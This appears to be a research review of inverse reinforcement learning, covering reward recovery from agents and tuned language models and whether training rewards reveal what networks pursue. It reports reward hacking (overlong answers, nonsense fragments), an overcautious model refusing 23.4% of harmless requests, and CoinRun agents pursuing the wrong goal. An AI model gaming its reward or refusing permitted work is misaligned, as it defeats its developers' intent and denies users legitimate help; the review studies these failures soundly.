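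The test used five simulated agents in mazes with five exits. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps to look ahead. It used a rough formula to estimate the value of the places it could reach, then chose a move with some randomness. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. Fitting a Boltzmann model showed no significant difference in β between the agents, although one searched 20 times as far as another.

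The method predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with a fixed budget of 20. These two models were weak baselines, since both did worse than random guessing among four directions, which would be right 25% of the time.

Jacob and colleagues attribute all the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, but they don't compare those rewards with the true ones. Some of the errors must come from the agents' own randomness, which even a perfect model couldn't predict. The test is therefore good evidence that the method can recover budgets, but much weaker evidence that it can recover rewards.

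The method could separate ability from preference because it was given the agents' search procedure and the form of their value formula. For an agent nobody built, the search procedure has to be guessed. Chess is a favourable case because the goal is known and computer search is a reasonable model of strong players. In human games, the inferred search budgets were larger for stronger players and when players had more time, as expected. However, the method predicted moves only slightly better than the best alternative, at 44.2% compared with 43.8%.

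### Inferring false beliefs

An agent can also plan perfectly and still fail because it is wrong about the world. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own internal model, which may be false. They infer that model and the animal's reward together.

Their test uses a neuroscience task called "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to it and stop close enough to earn a reward. The plain has no landmarks, so the agent estimates its position from the apparent motion of the ground and keeps track of how uncertain that estimate is.

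An agent that stops short of the target might overestimate its own speed or dislike effort. These two causes can produce different behaviour over many trials. An agent that thinks it moves 25% faster than it does will stop after 8 metres when the target is 10 metres away, and after 4 metres when it is 5 metres away. An agent that dislikes effort may go all the way to near targets and not try to reach distant ones.

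The method has two stages:

1. It trains a single network to act well for every combination of beliefs and rewards in a chosen family. The network receives the combination as an input, so it can imitate any agent in the family.
2. It searches for the combination that makes the observed movements most probable. The experimenter can't see what the agent perceived, so the method averages over simulated perceptions.

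Kwon and colleagues applied this method to simulated agents whose parameters they knew, using 500 attempts of about 5 to 15 steps each. Their estimates of the agents' beliefs and rewards were close to the true values. In an earlier paper with the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) also estimated where the agent thought it was at each moment, and these estimates closely matched the agent's actual beliefs.

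In both papers, the simulated agents belonged to the family that the method searched, so the behaviour model was correct except for a few unknown parameters. Every agent in the family is rational given its beliefs, which excludes anti-rational agents and fixed habits. Daptardar and colleagues call the joint problem ill-posed in general and say that solving it requires a sufficiently constrained model. They add that a good fit to a real animal wouldn't show that the animal belongs to the family. However, neuroscientists design the task, so they know which facts an animal could be wrong about.

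*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) suggests that some false beliefs can't be identified by observation alone. It studies people who learn from feedback that a cognitive bias distorts. If the distortion is constant, a biased person can act exactly like an unbiased person in a different environment, no matter how long someone observes them. If the person instead discounts bad news that conflicts with their beliefs, an experimenter can expose the bias by withholding all reward for a while.

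An observer who cannot determine what an agent believes about the world can still consider what it might do under each set of beliefs that fits its observed behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses this approach to identify the set of actions an agent might choose in a new situation.

### Learning from ranked attempts

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, infer a reward without modelling the agent's mistakes. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of poor attempts ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking. That reward may favour behaviour better than any of the attempts.

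T-REX trains a network to give each state a reward, so that the total is higher for better attempts. The probability that attempt j ranks above attempt i is

exp(R_j) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)],

where R_i and R_j are the totals. If they are 2 and 3, the network gives j a 73% chance of ranking higher. It compares short clips instead of whole attempts in most tasks, which yields thousands of training examples from a handful of attempts. A reward of zero everywhere can't explain any difference in rank, and the true reward with its sign flipped would put the attempts in the wrong order.

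For eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues saved copies of an agent partway through training on the true score. They recorded 12 playthroughs of each game at different skill levels as demonstrations, ranked them by score, and hid the score display from the reward network. They then trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The last column shows whether that reward kept rising with the true score in playthroughs that scored higher than the demonstrations.

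| Game | Best demonstration | New policy | Reward tracked the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poorly |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poorly |

The new policy beat the best demonstration in seven games, but in two of them the recovered reward matched the true score poorly. In Pong, it favoured long games that neither side clearly won. In Q\*bert, the policy learned a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Its very high score is therefore not evidence that T-REX inferred what the original agent was trained to do.

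Even where the learned reward tracked the score, it may have measured progress through the game rather than points. When T-REX compared clips from two playthroughs, the clip from the better one never started earlier than the other. Brown and colleagues say this encourages rewards that increase as the game goes on.

T-REX also worked well on two simulated robots that had to run or hop forward, but not always on a four-legged ant. In the better set of ant demonstrations, the best one covered a distance of 54.6, while the policy trained on the recovered reward covered only 7.3. Policies trained on the true reward reached 182. In all the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues added the true penalty for strong motor commands to the recovered reward, so T-REX didn't have to infer it.

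The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. In the hopping task, performance stayed fairly good with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations by watching videos, they agreed with the true order on 59–88% of the pairs, depending on the game, and the new policies beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

Rankings based on the true score give the method information about the true reward that an observer of an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have. People could rank the attempts instead, but the result would reflect their idea of the task, which might differ from the agent's.

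Brown and colleagues also tried a ranking that needs no judge, ordering the robots' attempts by when the agent made them during training, on the assumption that it improved with practice. Results were mostly similar to those from the true ranking, and the new policies again beat the best demonstrations in running and hopping tasks. This could work for an agent nobody built if someone can watch it learn, such as an animal picking up a new task or a network whose developers saved copies during training. The ranking would mislead the observer if the agent's goal changed along the way, because later attempts might then be worse by the earlier goal.

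## Can the reward that trained a language model be recovered from its outputs?

Developers of open language models often publish both the model they tuned by reinforcement learning and an earlier version, the baseline model. An observer can give both models the same prompts and look for a reward that explains how tuning changed the responses. In a known-reward test, the experimenter chooses the reward model used for tuning.

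### Working backwards from the probabilities

A model tuned on reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the baseline. For each prompt x, the tuned model π should maximise the average, over its own responses y, of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward and π₀ is the baseline model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets how much that divergence costs. In earlier sections, a large β meant that reward had a strong influence on behaviour. Here it means the opposite.

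The best policy, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem, is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging, as in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective shows why π\* is best. For any policy π, the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

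Suppose the baseline can give three responses to a prompt, and β is 1.

| Response | Baseline probability | True reward | Tuned probability | Log of tuned ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

Each log-ratio is below the true reward by log Z, which is 1.027. The gaps between responses are exactly 1, as they should be, because log Z is the same for all three and cancels when we subtract one log-ratio from another. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the general formula for this difference.

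If the rewards were 100, 101 and 102, the tuned model would be the same. The log-ratios therefore show which of two poems the reward model prefers, and by how much, but not whether it scores poems higher than recipes. The observer also needs to know β, since rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 would also produce the same tuned model.

This is still much less ambiguity than in the corridor, where an action's immediate reward is hard to separate from the rewards that follow it. A language model's whole response counts as one action with nothing after it, so only one number per prompt remains unknown.

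The formula assumes that tuning has reached the best policy, but developers often stop earlier. Suppose they stop when the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The log-ratios still put the responses in the right order, but the gaps are 0.80 and 0.12 instead of 1 and 1. An observer would wrongly conclude that the reward model gives B and C almost the same reward.

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out that one can use the formula to construct a "secret" reward for any preference-tuned model, even if its developers never used an explicit one. Finding a reward that fits a model is therefore no evidence that its developers used that reward.

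An observer who can read both models' probabilities can calculate the log-ratios directly. An observer with only the outputs can't estimate the probabilities by counting, because a response of a few hundred words almost never occurs twice, and has to train a network that generalises from a sample of responses. A separate network may be a good idea even when the probabilities are available. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that rewards calculated from a language model's own probabilities tend to do worse on unfamiliar text than rewards from an extra output layer on the same model, even with the same training data.

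### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues tuned two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (70 million and 410 million parameters), to write less toxic text. The true reward came from a toxicity classifier. To recover it, they added a linear layer to the frozen baseline model and trained that layer to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a larger penalty when it ranked a pair in the wrong order.

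They then used the recovered rewards to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Accuracy was 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. These figures measure agreement with human labels, not with the true reward. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the true reward, so neither is a perfect copy of it, since a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes.

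According to the appendix, the recovered 410M reward matched the true reward on 72.0% of the test comments. A failed reward that labeled every comment non-toxic matched the true reward on 64.2%, so the recovered reward was only 7.8 percentage points better than a constant answer.

The appendix also suggests lower accuracies than the headline figures. The 70M reward recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only 50% of the toxic ones. The test set had equal numbers of each, so the overall accuracy comes to 74.6%. The same calculation gives 84.6% for the 410M reward.

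Joselowitz and colleagues also edited some of the comments and scored them again. Rewording a notice about deleting a Wikipedia article barely changed the true reward, from 5.21 to 5.28, but lowered the 70M reward from 14.29 to 6.62 and the 410M reward from 18.28 to 7.75. Removing an insult from another comment raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but the 70M reward only from 1.37 to 1.39. These few hand-picked comments suggest that the recovered rewards can depend on wording that barely affects the true reward, and that an insult can have almost no effect on the 70M reward.

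A more basic problem is that the data may have contained part of the answer. The method paired non-toxic text from the tuned model with toxic text from the baseline, and its training used comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. A network trained on such pairs could learn to detect toxicity regardless of the reward used to tune the model.

One result counts against this explanation. The researchers also ran the method on a badly tuned 70M model, whose toxicity had hardly changed, and the accuracy of the recovered reward fell to 50%. If the labels alone had determined the recovered reward, the quality of the tuning shouldn't have mattered. A better control would be to tune a model for something unrelated to toxicity, such as short sentences, and still select the pairs by toxicity. If the method still returned a toxicity detector, we would know that the detector came from the selection.

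The 70M experiment produced 60 reward models, one after each training round of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences. Eight of these models classified comments about equally well but gave them quite different values. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it's a weakness for someone who wants to know which reward the developers used. Some of the variation may be harmless changes of scale or added constants, but the classification scores can't show how much.

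Retraining on the recovered reward is informative only for the 70M model. The original tuning reduced that model's rate of toxic output from 12.38% to 6.71%, and retraining gave 6.15%. For the 410M model, the original tuning reduced the rate only from 23.65% to 22.16%, so the retrained model's 22.29% is close to both the tuned and untuned rates.

### Telling the tuned model from the baseline

Beigi and colleagues train a reward network to distinguish one response by the tuned model from four by the baseline, all to the same prompt. This avoids selecting responses by their content.

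Solving this puzzle recovers the log-ratio. Suppose the network is given responses A and C from the earlier table and must identify which came from the tuned model. The probability that the tuned model gave C and the baseline gave A is 0.529 × 0.5 = 0.265. The probability of the reverse is 0.179 × 0.2 = 0.036. So C came from the tuned model with probability 88%, or odds of e² to 1. The network computes these odds as the exponential of the difference between its scores, so it must score C exactly 2 above A, which is the true difference between their log-ratios. This doesn't require the baseline's probabilities or Z. In general, the network's scores equal the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt.

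The researchers tested this with five public reward models, using each one to tune Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They compared the recovered reward with the true one, then retrained the baseline on the recovered reward. GPT-4 compared the retrained model's responses with those of the original tuned model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no overall preference for either model.

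| True reward model | Spearman rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

These are the best direct comparisons so far for language models. The rewards that the method recovered most accurately also produced the best models when used for retraining.

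The baseline earned an average true reward of 2.15, and the original tuned model earned 4.55. Retraining on the recovered reward gave 4.41, and imitating the tuned model's responses gave 3.78. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward network, did slightly better than the recovered reward, at 4.52. As with the control tasks, a method can reproduce the behaviour without producing a reward that anyone can inspect.

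Several claims in the paper's text are stronger than the results in its tables:

| | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | At least 0.89 for every reward model | 0.81–0.89 |
| Win rate after retraining | Within 2 points of 50% | 45.8–49.2% |
| Share of the gain in true reward recovered | 96–99% | About 94% on average |
| Loss on tests of knowledge and mathematics | Within 0.5 points | Up to 0.6 points |
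| Precision in detecting "hacked" responses | Above 90% | No such figure |

Most of these differences are small, but the first is not, since 0.89 is the best result in the table and not the worst.

The reported KL divergences are harder to interpret and trust than the win rates. The appendix gives some of them as ten times larger in one table than in another. In the main results, the divergence between the untuned baseline and the tuned model is only 0.046. If that figure covered whole responses, the two models' responses would be so similar that a judge couldn't reliably tell them apart, and the baseline would have to win at least 35% of comparisons, but it won only 18.2%. The figure may instead be an average per token (a word or part of a word).

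Beigi and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the correlations within prompts or across all of them. Correlations across prompts would partly measure the constant for each prompt, which the network can set arbitrarily. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem if both responses in each pair answer the same prompt.

The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, but 100,000 pairs gave no further improvement. Doubling the size of the network didn't help either. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the limit is how much information the responses contain. The tuning may partly explain the plateau, because more responses bring the network closer to the log-ratio, which differs from the true reward if tuning stopped early.

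The retraining test was also easier than a real audit would be, because the researchers reused the settings of the original tuning. Somebody studying another company's model would have to guess those settings, including the strength of the penalty.

### Splitting the reward into features

A reward network with 98 million parameters is no easier to interpret than the model it explains. Beigi and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of their reward network is linear, so the reward is a sum of contributions from the active features. For example, a response might get 0.8 for answering the question, 0.5 for its length and −0.3 for rudeness.

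They use this to look for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. The procedure needs a set of known hacked responses:

1. For each feature, calculate its average contribution to the reward of the hacked responses.
2. Subtract its average contribution to responses in general and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Flag the feature if the result is above 2 and it raises the reward of the hacked responses.

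For example, if a feature usually adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 to hacked responses, it would score 3 and be flagged.

In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the procedure flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described the text that activated them most strongly, and the descriptions fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model, it flagged 19 features related to refusals, hedging and stock phrases about safety.

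The method needs roughly 100–500 responses that someone has already identified as hacked, so Beigi and colleagues are only partly right that it found these patterns without being told what to look for. They acknowledge elsewhere that this requirement makes the method less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

The flagged features seem to affect behaviour. Further tuning the overcautious model with a penalty on those features reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The model still refused 91.2% of harmful requests, compared with 89.8% before. This is better evidence than the features' descriptions alone, since a feature can have a plausible label and no effect on behaviour.

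### What a narrowing distribution shows

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards. They turn each response into a list of numbers by averaging the language model's internal activity over the text, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each weight starts with a bell-shaped distribution around zero. The method then updates these distributions using pairs of responses, treating the tuned model's response as the preferred one. It splits the pairs into five rounds and starts each round from the distributions the previous one produced.

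The researchers used a toxicity classifier as the true reward and tested the recovered rewards by retraining Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. When they used the average reward after the first round, the model learned to hack it by responding to provocative prompts with inoffensive but nonsensical fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent, relevant text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

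The recovered rewards gave the tuned model's response the higher score in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a second experiment, with a reward model for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

To interpret the 73% accuracy, we would need to know how often the true reward picks out the tuned model's response on the same pairs. That rate can be below 100%, because a tuned model sometimes gives a worse response than the baseline. In the example with three responses, the true reward would pick out the tuned model's response only 71% of the time, with ties decided by a coin toss.

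The reported Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, also doesn't fit these accuracies. A wrong prediction gives the actual outcome a probability below 50%, so its squared difference is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the Brier score has to be at least 0.062, but Bou and colleagues report 0.053. The accuracy and the Brier score must come from different pairs or use different definitions of a correct answer.

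Their main claim is that the rounds reduce non-identifiability. They measure this by the log determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. It was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five rounds. Accuracy hardly differed, at 76.0% for the single round and 75.2% for the five.

Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so there should be 2,048 weights. The logarithm combines the variances of all of them, so a drop of 701 means that the typical weight's variance fell by only about 29%.

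It's also unclear what caused the narrowing. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in rounds. If the single round used one fifth of the data, the narrowing may come from having more data. If it used all the data, the narrowing must come from the approximation.

The approximation is a concern because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always appear together, such as swearing and exclamation marks. The observer can learn from the data that their weights add up to −2, but not whether the weights are −2 and 0, −1 and −1, or 0 and −2. An exact calculation would still allow all of these possibilities however much data came in. The approximation's distribution would keep narrowing around −1 for each weight, even though the data had not ruled out the alternatives. If the observer then applied this reward to text with exclamation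 marks but no swearing, it could be badly wrong while appearing certain.

More data can remove some ambiguity, and the improvement after the first round suggests that it did. But a narrower distribution doesn't show how much of the remaining ambiguity has gone, or whether the true reward is a weighted sum of these features at all. A simple check would be whether the true reward's scores stay inside the predicted range as that range narrows.

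Bou and colleagues also use the variance of the recovered reward to flag responses for which that reward is unreliable. The variance correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with how far a response was from the training data. Much of this follows from the formula, because when the reward is a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights, its variance grows as the features move away from their average. The variance can still be useful for finding unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, they could identify the affected responses much better from the variance (0.86–0.88) than from the toxicity classifier (0.55–0.58), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

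### Learning from the pairs that the reward gets wrong

In *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), the same team tried another way to reduce the ambiguity. Their method, failure-aware IRL, concentrates on pairs that the recovered reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. It adds a second set of weights to correct these "failures" and requires a larger gap between the two scores.

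They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit the data. The proof is correct, but we learn little from it about ambiguity in the maximum margin version. Suppose the method first requires a gap of at least 1 in every pair, then raises this to 2 for the failures. Any reward that met the first requirement also meets the second if we double it, and doubling a reward doesn't change the ranking of responses. The stricter requirement therefore excludes small versions of a reward but doesn't exclude any ranking that the first requirement allowed.

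The experiments again used a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Patel and colleagues measured how well each recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text, using the F1 score (which combines the share of toxic text that was flagged with the share of flagged text that was toxic). They also measured each recovered reward's distance from the true reward, using a simplified version of STARC that ignores differences in scale and added constants. The table shows the results for Pythia-410M with maximum entropy IRL.

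| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from the recovered reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

According to the text, the version in the second row came closest to the true reward, but the table shows that it was further away than ordinary IRL. It matched the reward worst, even though it was the best at detecting toxicity. With maximum margin IRL, the distance also rose, from 0.686 to 0.850, while the F1 score improved.

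This is a reason to be cautious about classification scores, which much of this work relies on. To classify text, a reward only has to score toxic and non-toxic responses on opposite sides of a threshold. Requiring larger gaps between difficult pairs can improve classification while distorting the reward's estimate of how much better one response is than another.

Only the version with toxicity labels moved closer to the true reward, and those labels give it information that an observer of an unfamiliar model might not have. Its distance of 0.628 still isn't especially small. If the scores followed a normal distribution, that distance would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80, compared with 0.75 for ordinary IRL and 0.66 for the version in the second row.

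The failure-aware reward did better when it was used for retraining. A model retrained on it produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. This test used a different language model, SmolLM2-360M, so the result doesn't directly contradict the distances. It is consistent with the control tasks, where the most accurate reward wasn't always the best for training.

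### Rewards for each step of a response

Much of the newer work on IRL for language models, such as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), aims to train better models rather than check existing ones. *rePIRL* (2026) assumes that the observed model was trained on a reward, but it explicitly aims to recover a reward from the same family, not that exact reward. It does this to combine the recovered reward with others and teach a model new skills.

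*rePIRL* also gives a reward for every token instead of one for the whole response, which brings back the shaping ambiguity. Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps and gets a reward of 1 for the correct answer. A reward of one third for each correct step, with the credit taken back after a later mistake, adds up to the same total and leads to the same behaviour. The model's responses therefore can't show whether its developers rewarded each step or only the answer.

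A learned reward for reasoning can also become a poor measure of whether the answers are right. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a version of AIRL, the adversarial method, to worked solutions. During training, the learned reward sometimes kept rising without any lasting improvement in the share of correct answers, and this happened more often when the method gave rewards at more points in the solution. The discriminator's accuracy can be misleading too, since it could fall toward 50% without the answers getting better.

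Tasks with a definite right answer make such failures easier to detect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses arithmetic questions that a language model solves with one to five calls to simple tools, such as "add" or "divide". The method learns from demonstrators that make mistakes at different rates. For each test question, the experimenter has the best sequence of calls and a slightly worse one, and can check which gets the higher score.

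Such a test covers only the kinds of question it includes. One open question listed in *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) is when a language model's behaviour is enough to identify its reward, especially once the prompts change. None of the toxicity or helpfulness experiments involved tuning two models on rewards that agree on ordinary prompts and differ on unusual ones, then checking whether the method could tell them apart.

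## Does recovering the training reward show what a trained network pursues?

Two rewards that agree on ordinary prompts but differ on unusual ones are a problem for training as well as for the observer. If they give the same scores throughout training, nothing pushes the network toward one rather than the other. In a new situation, the network may behave as if its developers had chosen the wrong one.

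Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, draw the distinctions that a known-reward test can blur:

| | What it is | How an experimenter can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The reward that the training process maximised | By having chosen it |
| Behavioural objective | The reward that best explains what the network does | By inferring it from behaviour |
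| Internal objective | A goal represented inside the network, which it uses to choose between possible plans | By finding it in the network, if it exists |

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective that perfect IRL would recover from its behaviour. Every system has one, if only in a trivial sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose it for that purpose, and the cap does not search through plans. Its behaviour still maximises a reward of 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else. A network that had learned only a set of reflexes would likewise have a behavioural objective but no internal one.

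### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that trained agents can behave as if they had a different reward from the one they were trained on. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and earns 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

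Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins throughout the level. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end picked up more of them than a policy that couldn't see coins would have, so "go right" doesn't perfectly describe them either.

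In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

Suppose an IRL method is given a CoinRun agent's behaviour only from the training levels, where the coin is always at the end. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit this behaviour equally well, but a known-reward test counts only the first as correct. If the data also include levels where the coin has moved, the evidence favours the reward for reaching the end. A method that infers this reward scores worse on the test than one that always returns the coin reward, even though it describes the agent better.

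The training reward is the right answer when a computer solves for the policy exactly, as in the corridor. Experiments that observe an agent in several environments, such as those by Rolland and colleagues, usually compute a new policy for each environment from the same reward. But a trained network keeps the same weights in every environment, so its behaviour in a new one depends on what it happened to learn during training.

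Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine what the right behaviour is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the developers wanted it to pursue the shape or the colour.

The CoinRun agents also show that a goal found inside a network can differ from the one that explains its behaviour. During training, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. Although the training reward was for the coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the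 actor continued right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. The actor doesn't use the critic's estimates to choose its moves, so they aren't an internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Still, someone who mistook them for the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Does the reward predict this agent?

Retraining can hide the same problem, because it tests whether a recovered reward is good for learning the task, not whether it predicts what the original agent will do. If a method returned the coin reward, a new agent trained on it in varied levels would collect the coins and get an excellent score, even though the original agent would still run past them.

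A test of prediction could work like this:

1. Observe the agent in some situations and hold back others, including some in which plausible rewards favour different actions.
2. Infer a reward, then use it to calculate how likely each action is in the situations held back. If this requires training new policies, train several from different starting conditions and average their choices.
3. Train a plain copy of the agent's policy on the same observations, by behavioural cloning.
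4. Compare the probabilities that the reward and the copy gave to the agent's actual choices.

Suppose the corridor robot is a network that has only seen the charger in cell 3, and it moves right from cell 2 85% of the time. Someone moves the charger to cell 1, and the robot still moves right just as often. A reward for being at the right-hand end predicts this correctly, with an average log-probability of −0.42. The true reward predicts that the robot will move right only 15% of the time, and its average is −1.64, which is worse than the −0.69 from a coin toss.

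The copy predicts the network's behavior here as well as the reward for the right-hand end does. To be useful, a reward should predict better than the copy somewhere, for example in a longer corridor with cells that the copy has no data on. It could also predict worse. If someone swaps the controls and the network has no way to detect this, it will keep issuing the "right" command as often as before. The copy predicts that, and so does the reward made of the logarithms of the action probabilities, which was useless for retraining. That reward is the most accurate one for an agent that runs on habit, although it tells us the least about a goal.

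Good predictions don't guarantee a correct reward either. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues found that the rewards learned with their best-predicting planner were almost worthless. But bad predictions show that the reward, the behaviour model or both are wrong.

Researchers have also used prediction to check values inferred from language models. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say in situations such as being served a friend's disappointing cake. From the answers, they inferred how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be one or the other. The inferred weights predicted held-back answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. This was not a very demanding test, because the held-back answers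 came from the same kinds of situation and random weights are easy to beat. A baseline that copied each model's answers would have been a better comparison.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn prediction into a score. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a reward predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. In an MDP, the score of a policy π for a reward U is

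MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ],

where π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U with rationality β, and |A| is the number of actions.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. With the best-fitting β, the predicted probability of moving toward the cheese is also 80%, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Guessing would give −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

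Doubling the reward doesn't change the MEG score, because β adjusts to compensate. An agent always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese reward, the same as one that always runs toward it. MEG therefore doesn't distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

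If the reward is unknown, the method searches for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues compared this fitted reward with the true one in CliffWorld, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The agents in the table were optimal for the true reward, and the researchers varied the number of goal squares.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted reward |
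|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With two or more goal squares, the fitted reward predicted the agent better than the reward it was optimal for. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone describes its behavior more precisely. They also suggest that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. This can't fully explain the lower scores, because they prove that an agent whose policy is the only optimal one gets the maximum score however easy the task is. The lower scores probably reflect ties between equally good actions, or a search that stopped before β was high enough. The search for a fitted reward was also imperfect, since with one goal square it found nothing that predicted the agent as well as the true reward.

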